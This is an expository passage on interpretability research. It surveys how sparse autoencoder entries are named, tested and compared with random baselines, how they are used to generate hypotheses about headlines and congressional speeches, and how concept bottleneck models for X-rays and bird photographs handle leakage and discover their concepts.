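73,728 entries are too many to name by hand, so researchers use a language model. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated an entry most strongly and asked for a short description of what they shared. To score the description, they gave it to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini along with 100 other passages, half that activated the entry and half random ones that did not. The second copy had to predict from the description which passages activated the entry. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, and guessing would give 0.5.

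This test is lenient towards names that are too broad. If an entry responds only to rabbits, "animals" will score almost as well as "rabbits", because few random passages mention any animal. A stricter test appears in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025). They compare texts that activate the entry strongly with texts that activate it weakly, so a name has to pick out what makes the difference. They have a language model write three candidate names and keep the one with the highest *F1 score*:

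*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

*Recall* is the share of the strongly activating texts that the name fits. *Precision* is the share of the texts fitting the name that activate the entry strongly. If a name fits 90 of 100 strongly activating texts and 30 of 100 weakly activating ones, recall is 0.9, precision is 90/120 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.82.

Both scores measure whether a name describes when an entry is active. Neither shows that the language model uses the entry for anything.

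### Two tests with concepts chosen in advance

If SAEs separate the concepts that neurons mix together, their entries should make it easier to detect a given concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a tweet is happy, or a headline made the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the text's last word or word piece.

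The researchers built each SAE classifier by picking the 16 or 128 entries whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitting a logistic regression to them. They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods that used the activations directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network. To imitate an analyst choosing among methods, they chose whichever did best on validation data for each task and measured its accuracy on new texts, both with and without SAE classifiers among the options. They chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers lowered accuracy slightly on average.

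Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help when data are poor, since a classifier built on a few meaningful entries is less able to fit noise. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave SAEs an advantage on average. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, such as when they were in another language, the SAE classifiers often did worse than plain logistic regression.

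The names gave some insight into these failures. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the classifier used eight entries. According to their automatic names, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living-room entry raised the AUC on the altered texts slightly, by 0.024 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

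*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 500 concepts, with texts that a language model wrote to include or avoid each one. Peng and colleagues report that four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. These methods include logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

The benchmark also tests *steering*, which means making a model bring a concept into its answer. If a user asks where to go today, a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge should mention the bridge and still answer the question. To steer with an SAE, the analyst raises the entry for the bridge while the model writes. GPT-4o gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. Telling the model in the prompt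 to mention the concept and fine-tuning it on answers that contained the concept both worked better than the SAE.

The SAE performed poorly partly because of how its entries were chosen. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched entries to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength separately for each entry. Steering then worked nearly as well as a kind of fine-tuning that needs little compute, though still not as well as prompting. They consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

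### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues accept these negative results but think the tests address the wrong question. In both tests, someone specifies a concept and the method then has to detect it or act on it, which gives SAEs no obvious advantage. Rebuilding the activations from an SAE's code loses some information, so a classifier that uses the code has less to work with than one that uses the activations themselves. But logistic regression needs someone to specify the concept first, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts from which the analyst can select the ones that matter for her question.

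By "unknown" concepts, they mean unlisted ones. A newspaper editor, for example, may not have known that surprise predicts clicks.

They also argue that unreliable entries can still be useful for discovery. Suppose an entry for surprise misses a third of the surprising headlines. It is a poor detector, but it may be good enough as a source of ideas, because once the analyst has the word "surprise" she can have every headline labelled for it and discard the SAE. If the entry misled her, she will see that from the labels.

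The distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover all the negative evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for spurious correlations and faulty labels in datasets, which is much closer to discovery. The SAEs seemed promising until the researchers improved the simpler methods, which then performed equally well. Other methods can also produce concepts as outputs. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, asked a language model to propose them. The argument therefore needs a comparison between SAEs and other ways of discovering concepts.

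### What gets a headline clicked

Movva and colleagues made such a comparison on several datasets. One comes from the website Upworthy, which showed visitors one of several headlines for the same article at random and recorded the clicks. The task is to find concepts that predict which of two headlines was clicked more often. Another dataset contains speeches from the United States Congress of 2005 to 2007, where the concepts should predict the speaker's party. A third contains restaurant reviews with star ratings.

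Their method has three steps:

1. Turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers from a general-purpose OpenAI model, and train a TopK SAE on the embeddings. It needs only about a thousand entries, since it has to cover one kind of text and not the whole language.
2. Predict the outcome from the entries with *Lasso*, a regression with a penalty that forces most of the weights to exactly zero. Raise or lower the penalty until 20 entries remain.
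3. Have a language model name those 20 entries.

The researchers checked the names on texts that the method had not used. GPT-4o-mini marked which of the 20 concepts each text contained. The researchers then fitted a single regression on all 20 labels and counted the concepts with a significant effect, using a threshold of 0.0025 to allow for the 20 tests. This check does not use the SAE and measures only whether the named concepts predict the outcome.

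They compared the sparse autoencoder method with three others. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome through a narrow layer, then uses a language model to name that layer's neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. The table gives the number of significant concepts out of 20, then how well all 20 together predict the outcome (AUC for headlines and speeches, share of variance explained for reviews).

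| Method | Headlines | Speeches | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.70) | 15 (0.76) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 8 (0.65) | 11 (0.58) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 10 (0.64) | 12 (0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 5 (0.68) | 12 (0.78) |

In total, 45 of the SAE's 60 concepts were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the other methods. The gap in predictive power was much smaller. HypoGeniC even predicted better than the SAE on the reviews, but partly with concepts such as overall disappointment with the meal, which more or less restates a low rating. The SAE's concepts for bad reviews included food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

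Headlines did better if they mentioned surprise, shock or an embarrassing situation. They did worse if they included a question for the reader or described something that benefits a community. Each concept predicts very little by itself, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58. In Congress, criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy suggested that the speaker was a Democrat, and talk of illegal immigration suggested a Republican.

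Some of this was new even though both datasets had been studied before. An earlier analysis of the speeches had listed 300 partisan phrases, such as "oil companies", which Democrats used more. Counting those phrases gives an AUC of 0.61. For this comparison, Movva and colleagues generated 100 concepts, and adding the 33 that were significant raised the AUC to 0.74. The concepts are also easier to interpret than the phrases. One concept was criticism of oil companies, while the phrase "oil companies" doesn't show whether the speaker approves of them.

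The method was cheap too. The speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with about 15 hours and $70 for NLParam.

The researchers also ran a test with known answers. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether each method could recover the topics from the marks alone. The average F1 between the true and recovered topics was 0.58 for the SAE, 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two methods. The SAE recovered two topics exactly. Its versions of the other three were slightly too broad or too narrow. For example, it found highways in New York State when the real topic was roads in the north-eastern states.

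Movva and colleagues also prove that a good name for a predictive entry must itself be predictive. They measure predictiveness by *separation*, the average outcome for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it, ignoring the sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the name's separation can differ from the entry's by at most

*(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts where the concept is absent and where the entry is inactive)*

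If precision is 0.75 and both the concept and the entry occur in 5% of texts, the limit is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. The largest separation they found for any headline concept was also 0.26. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for names of that quality, and the evidence for them has to come from the check on unused texts.

### From the data to the network

These concepts explain clicks and party membership rather than any network's predictions. The embedding model was only a convenient way to turn text into numbers, and had no effect on which headlines people clicked.

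Even as an explanation of the clicks, the result is a correlation. Upworthy randomised which headline a visitor saw, so the difference in clicks between two headlines is caused by the headlines. But two headlines for the same article differ in many ways, and one that mentions surprise may also be vaguer, which could also affect clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for background variables they choose when they select the entries, but this doesn't help with variables nobody thought of.

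An analyst could use the same three steps on a network by replacing the clicks with the network's outputs, such as a hiring model's decisions on a few thousand CVs. Peng and colleagues suggest this kind of use. She would get a list of concepts that correlate with the decisions, possibly including one she would never have tested. She would still have to edit a concept in some CVs, as Matton and colleagues did with their questions, to find out whether it influences the decisions.

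If the SAE is trained on the network's own activations, she can also intervene inside the network. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and co-workers (2025) used a close relative of an SAE to study how a language model writes rhymes. The model wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and then "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Right after the first line, one active entry stood for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit". This suggested that the model had picked its rhyme before starting the second line, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. Few people would have thought to test for "rabbit" at the end of a line about a carrot.

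The rabbit experiment is better evidence than the best-known intervention of this kind, in which Anthropic raised an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge until its chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer. That experiment showed that the entry's direction can change the output when raised far enough. The entry for "rabbit" was already active while the model was writing normally, so intervening on it tests what the entry ordinarily does.

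### Planted directions

Successes like the rabbit don't show how much an SAE misses. To measure that, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known parts. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. Then they trained four popular kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

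When all the directions were equally common, the TopK version recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries across a whole batch of examples instead of in each one, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. These three still explained about 67% of the variation in the activations.

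In real text, a few concepts are common and most are rare. When the researchers imitated this pattern, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from directions that are mostly wrong.

The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% account for slightly more than half of all occurrences, so recovering 7 to 9% is less bad than it sounds. It is still a problem for someone looking for unlisted concepts, because a shortcut such as a watermark or a hospital tag may well be rare.

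The artificial test is also harsh in some ways. It uses 32 random directions for every dimension, and nobody knows whether language models represent that many. TopK's advantage on the test also disappeared on real activations.

### How random is a random SAE?

With a real language model, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested whether trained SAEs score better than three restricted versions that can't have learned much. The *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions and trains only the rest. The *frozen encoder* keeps its random initial weights, so training has little effect on which texts activate an entry. The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

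The main result is for the soft-frozen version, which had an average naming score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It did as well in an editing test (0.73 against 0.72). In that test, the researchers take the code for a word such as "Paris" and replace some of its entries with the values for "Tokyo". The model's answers should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language its people speak. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving the others unchanged.

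Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful directions. The strength of their evidence depends on how random the soft-frozen version is. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees from its random start. The final direction, with length 1, then has a part of length 0.8 along the start and a part of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Training can point the second part in any direction at right angles to the start. So even if a concept lies at right angles to the start, the entry can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

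The researchers calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting directions having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but not a cosine of 0.6. They also found that most directions in an ordinary SAE were still close to their starting points after 10% of the training, when the SAE already explained 82% of the variation, compared with 86% at the end. The soft-frozen version may therefore be more like an SAE that stopped training early than a random one.

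Another problem with the naming score is that it depends only on when an entry is active. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen version trains its encoder without restriction. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer comparison for naming, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7.

The stricter versions also did worse on most other tests. The table shows averages over three training runs of BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries.

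| Version | Variation explained | Detecting a concept with one entry | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 for editing, because it would always fail on the intended fact and always leave the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than making no change. In a later layer of the same model, however, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a bad one there.

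The detection results support the researchers better. Fully random directions reduce accuracy very little, and guessing would give 0.50. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, one is likely to track almost any common concept. Tightening the soft-frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lets directions turn by only 18 degrees, also lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

On balance, these baselines show that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE's directions are right, but not that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. The directions matter little for the headline study, because its check on new texts uses only the names. However, none of its three competitors was a partly random SAE, so we don't know how much of the success depended on learned directions.

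### Training the dictionary again

If an SAE's entries reflect real parts of a language model, a second SAE should find many of the same ones. On the vision model DINOv2, standard SAEs agreed only partly across runs. Two papers from 2026 examined whether SAEs agree on text, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They paired up the entries one to one, and counted a pair as the same only if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These are the shares of entries that passed for Gemma-2-2B:

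| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on less data rebuilt the activations almost as well as the reference, and their individual entries detected concepts about as well. Two SAEs can therefore score about equally well on the standard measures even though their dictionaries are mostly different. In one moderately similar pair of entries, the one from the SAE trained on less data responded to medical terms, and the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

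These figures may overstate how well SAEs agree across runs. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching entries have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, and runs with different starting weights might agree less. They cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights learned substantially different entries. Another study they cite found that the unstable entries contribute little to the reconstruction and together span much the same space in every run.

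Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of elementary concepts, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE recovers the most common ones first. A larger SAE should then keep the concepts a smaller one found and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

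The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg required a match only between decoder directions, and a larger dictionary has more candidates for each match. They also studied embeddings of whole texts, while Ghosh and colleagues studied activations for single tokens. Both results are compatible with common concepts reappearing reliably and rare ones not, as the results with planted directions also suggested. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that more common entries were more likely to persist.

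Entries in small dictionaries can also mix meanings, as neurons do. One entry in a dictionary of 4,096 entries responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *Metamorphosis* and the robots of the *Transformers* films. The dictionary of 131,072 had separate entries for the films and the electrical devices. An analyst who had only the smaller dictionary might have named the entry "transformation" and missed that it also responded to the films.

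An analyst can guard against some of this by training several SAEs and checking which concepts recur. A concept that appears in only one of them may still be real, and if it predicts clicks on new headlines, it doesn't matter that the other runs missed it. But if a concept is absent from the dictionary, she can't conclude that the model doesn't use it.

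## Birds and knee X-rays: models that must predict through concepts

The methods described so far look for concepts in a network that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to predict a set of concepts from the input, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this old design for modern networks and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The design appears to settle whether the concepts influence the answer, because the input can affect the answer only through them. But this helps only if each score measures the concept it is named after and the list covers everything the task needs.

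### From pixels to concepts to an answer

If *x* is the input, the model computes

*predicted answer = f(g(x))*

where *g* turns the input into one number per concept and *f* turns those numbers into an answer. Almost any network can become a bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have as many numbers as there are concepts, and train each number to match one concept. People have to label the concepts in the training data, but not in new inputs.

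The two parts can learn in three ways:

- *Independent*: train *g* to predict the concepts, and separately train *f* on the concept labels that people supplied.
- *Sequential*: train *g* first, then train *f* on the predictions of *g*, so that *f* can adapt to its mistakes.
- *Joint*: train both at once to minimise *error in the answer + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)*. A small λ lets the model neglect the concepts, and with λ = 0 it is an ordinary network.

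The first task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use to decide the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The concept labels for the birds were unreliable, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote within that species.

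| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade (RMSE) | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict both the species and the concepts without having to base its species prediction on the concepts, and it misclassified only 16.2% of the birds. The concept labels were therefore useful for identifying birds, and accuracy fell because the bottleneck models had to rely on the concepts alone.

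The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. Linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong. This favors training with the concepts from the start if people already know which ones matter.

### Correcting a bone spur

Suppose *f* is linear and computes the grade as

*grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.1 × calcification*

For one knee, *g* returns 1 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 1 for calcification, so the grade is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.6. A radiologist sees that the spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. The change, 0.4 × (0 − 2) = −0.8, is exactly how much the spur score affected this prediction. It can be calculated without computing a gradient or editing the X-ray.

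Koh and colleagues emphasise that this influence is inside the model, not in the patient. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but correcting a model's estimate of the swelling can still improve its prediction.

The researchers simulated radiologists' corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten were correct, presumably because its *f* had learned from true labels. Corrections helped less when *f* was linear, as in the example above, than when it was a small network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

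For the birds, the researchers corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several such corrections. The researchers acknowledge that these results are optimistic, because they treated the usual wing colour for the species as the "correct" one. Each correction therefore gave the model information about the species that a birdwatcher looking at an unusual individual might not have had.

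In one case, replacing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. This was a joint model that Koh and colleagues trained on the X-rays with λ = 0.01.

### When "bone spurs" means more than bone spurs

In a second hypothetical knee, the true value for spurs is 2, but the joint model gives it 2.5 because the cartilage looks badly worn and the list has no concept for that. The spur score then adds 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 to the grade, and the explanation attributes all of it to spurs, although 0.2 came from the cartilage. If a radiologist corrects the score to 2, the model loses the information about the cartilage, and its grade may get worse.

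Researchers call this *leakage*, meaning that a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't cover. Yes-or-no concepts can leak too, because most models pass *f* a probability instead of a yes or no. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 both mean that the bird very likely has black wings, but *f* can use the difference to help predict the species.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck models on the same two datasets and examined them with methods for explaining trained networks. They found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures. These explanation methods can mislead, as the saliency maps did, and the researchers say their results depend heavily on λ.

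An experiment by Koh and colleagues supports this. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test pictures, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to many species sharing a concept, so that it appears against many backgrounds in training. But the bottleneck models also got about 7% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs, so the concept scores probably contained some information about the background.

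Leakage can be worse in *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a list of numbers to gain accuracy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, found that changing only the backgrounds of bird photographs often changed these lists considerably. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that these models may be even less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks.

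Leakage can be measured in bits. In a group of patients who all have bone spurs, half of them with severe arthritis, knowing that a patient has spurs gives 0 bits of information about severity. If the model's spur score is always 0.95 for the severe cases and 0.90 for the others, the score gives 1 bit, all of it leaked. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines one score for leakage about the answer and another for leakage between concepts, and finds both kinds in concept embedding models. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests a related measure, mostly on artificial data. The measure's stability depended on the kind of classifier used to estimate the information, so a single leakage figure for a real model may be unreliable.

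The usual remedies are to train *f* and *g* separately and to round every concept to 0 or 1. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared models with and without rounding. On the birds, accuracy was 67.3% with rounded concepts and 67.5% with probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it was 38.0% with rounded concepts and 39.3% with probabilities. These differences don't measure leakage directly, since a probability also conveys uncertainty about whether a concept is present. Rounding alone can't rule out leakage, because eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and a jointly trained model could still use some of its 112 concepts that way.

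Park's own model keeps the yes-or-no concepts but lets a correction to one of them update the others. Suppose the model assigns a bird equal probabilities of fitting a dark profile and a pale one. A black crown has a probability of 0.9 in the dark profile and 0.1 in the pale one; for a black throat, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Once a user confirms the black crown, the probability of the dark profile rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This model identified 72.4% of the birds correctly, more than the version that used probabilities, and Park reports no sign of leakage.

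### What an expert list costs

The ten arthritis concepts work well because doctors define the grade by signs like these, whereas nobody defines a bird species by 112 attributes that crowdworkers can tick. On the birds, the joint model made clearly fewer mistakes than the sequential one (19.9% against 24.3%). Unlike sequential training, joint training can change the concepts to suit the task. Koh and colleagues describe this as refining the concepts, but it could equally be leakage that makes up for gaps in the list, and the error rates don't show which it is.

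Another way to make up for gaps in the concept list is a *side channel*, a direct connection from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts. The model then doesn't need to hide extra information in the concept scores, but corrections become unreliable. Suppose the side channel in the first knee example has also detected the false spur and adds 0.6 to the grade. When the radiologist sets spurs to 0, the grade drops by 0.8, but the side channel's 0.6 remains. Koh and colleagues suggest penalising the side channel or training it not to use the listed concepts. The accuracy added by a side channel restricted in this way would indicate how much the list leaves out, though not which concepts are missing, much like the unattributed remainder in the method of Rane and colleagues.

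### Lists written by a language model

Labelling ten concepts on 36,369 X-rays takes a lot of expert time. The *label-free* bottleneck, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the experts with two models. A language model lists concepts that might distinguish the classes, given their names. Filters remove phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or another concept, or rarely a good match for the images. CLIP, which matches images with captions, scores how well each remaining concept fits each picture, and these scores take the place of human labels. The final layer is linear and sparse. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method for comparison in *AnyBottle*, aiming for 25 to 35 concepts per class.

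These labels are only as accurate as CLIP's judgement, which Park notes may not reflect what is in an individual picture. Some of the proposed concepts are not visible at all. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) found statements about where a species breeds and what it eats in explanations that earlier methods had given for bird photographs.

A more basic difficulty for an analyst worried about shortcuts is that the language model is given only the class names, not the photographs. Asked about benign and malignant skin lesions, it can suggest irregular borders, but nothing in the class names would lead it to suggest a coloured sticker beside the lesion.

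### Discovering the concepts first

Rao and colleagues reversed the order in *Discover-then-Name*. They started with directions that an SAE had found in CLIP, already named with common English words, and then built a bottleneck model by training a sparse linear classifier on the SAE's entries. The SAE was trained on a general collection of captioned pictures, so the same concepts could be used for every task. The table gives accuracy with one of the larger CLIP models. LaBo is another method whose concept list comes from a language model.

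| Method | ImageNet | Scenes (Places365) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP, without concepts | 80.2% | 55.1% | 83.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 82.1% |
| LaBo | 78.9% | not reported | 81.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.4% | 50.6% | 77.4% |

With a smaller CLIP model, LaBo was ahead on CIFAR-100, by 69.1% to 67.5%. The discovered list is also long, with 4,096 entries in the version that Stammer and colleagues tested.

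Rao and colleagues asked people whether the pictures that most activated a concept had something in common, and whether the concept's name fitted. People rated the SAE's concepts as more coherent and more accurately named than CLIP's own neurons. The study didn't include concept lists written by a language model, so it can't show which kind makes more sense to people. The names also depend on the vocabulary they are chosen from. When the researchers removed "bridge" from it, two concepts for different kinds of bridge were renamed "Prague" and "Lisbon", so a reader of the explanation would think the model had recognised a city.

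Rao and colleagues also tested whether the concepts influenced predictions. They trained a model on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, allowing it five concepts per class. Then they deleted every concept that didn't describe a bird. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land and from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water, so the deleted concepts had clearly affected the predictions. Accuracy fell by less than two points for the combinations seen in training. The model still did much better on water birds on water (91.4%) than on land, so some of the remaining "bird" concepts may have carried information about the background.

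### Adding one missing concept at a time

*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, keeps only the SAE entries that a task needs. It begins with an ordinary classifier, the *teacher*, and an SAE that learned 8,192 entries from the same image features. It then builds the list in rounds:

1. Fit the teacher's class scores as a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far, and find the 200 photographs with the largest errors.
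2. In these photographs, find the patches that mattered to the teacher's answer but not to the bottleneck's. Shortlist up to 30 entries that are active there.
3. Add the entry with the highest score, *‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖*, where *cⱼ* lists how active entry *j* is in each photograph and *R* holds the remaining errors.

With three photographs and one class, the errors might be (2, 0, 1). An entry equally active in all three photographs, (1, 1, 1), scores 3/√3 = 1.73. An entry active only in the first, (1, 0, 0), scores 2. An entry with activity (2, 0, 1) scores 5/√5 = 2.24 and joins the list, because its activity matches the errors exactly. On an easy set of ten classes, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

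The rounds stop when the bottleneck comes close enough to the teacher's accuracy or no longer improves. The final classifier then trains on the first concepts in the list, using a different number at each step and setting the rest to zero, so that it learns to predict from any number of them. For a new photograph, it can add concepts in order until its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts for a gorilla and 14 for a difficult picture of a polar bear.

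| Task | Concepts | Accuracy compared with the teacher (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy classes | 34 | +0.3 | 0.44 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 0.34 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 0.40 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 0.27 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 0.29 |

The consistency score is computed automatically and is higher when the image regions that most activate a concept are similar in meaning. Stammer and colleagues compared AnyBottle with four other methods, including Discover-then-Name and the label-free bottleneck. AnyBottle used fewer concepts on all but one dataset. Its concepts were also more consistent in 22 of 24 comparisons, which scored whole images instead of regions. With about 94 concepts, AnyBottle also classified news articles as accurately (90.4%) as a linear classifier on the full dictionary,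 which had 31,477 active entries.

As a control, they replaced the selection procedure with random choices. On the flowers, 231 random concepts beat the teacher's accuracy by 1.0 point, about as much as the 166 selected ones did. Selection made a large difference on the skin lesions, where random concepts fell 11.7 points behind the teacher, and it improved consistency on every dataset. But as with the completeness score, many different lists can recover the same predictions, so a bottleneck's agreement with its teacher is weak evidence of what the teacher used.

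Nobody systematically checked that the concepts made sense. An AI agent named them by generating and editing pictures and observing how each entry responded. It named one entry a fuel nozzle at a petrol station, but several of the pictures that activated it seemed to show the handle of a chainsaw. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person review the names, though this is hardly realistic for 8,192 concepts, as it is for 34. They also note that a bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut the teacher uses, and that the list can't include any concept missing from the SAE.

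### Captions in place of concept scores

In July 2026, Cagliyan and colleagues described a method that needs no list of concepts during training. A model writes several captions for each photograph, and a program deletes the class names from them. A separate text classifier, which never sees the photograph, predicts the class from the captions. After training, the researchers find the concepts by deleting a phrase from a caption and measuring how far the score of the correct class falls. If the score for a species is 5.0 with "red throat patch" and 3.8 without it, the phrase gets a score of 1.2. They then group similar phrases and add up their scores.

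The classifier identified 76.9% of the birds in the photographs Koh and colleagues used, and 73.9% of the images in ImageNet. On flowers it reached only 84.2%, while the other bottleneck models in the comparison reached 94 to 99%, so the captions must have left out much of what distinguishes one flower from another.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage, because the classifier can't influence the caption writer during training. That rules out the private code that joint training makes possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a phrase describes something in the picture. A caption writer that recognises a species could produce the phrase "red throat" because the species usually has one. Deleting the phrase would then measure how the wording affects the prediction, not how the bird's appearance does.

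The researchers checked the concepts mostly with other models. GPT-3.5 classified 92% of the bird phrases as associated with the right species, compared with 86% of the phrases in a language-model list. GPT-3.5 did not process the photographs, so this tests only whether a phrase suits the species in general. The only human judgements came from the researchers themselves, who marked which concepts fitted a few example pictures.

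They also took the 20 species that the model most often got wrong and added each species' top phrase to its captions. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. Some improvement was almost certain, because they had chosen each phrase for raising the score of its species.

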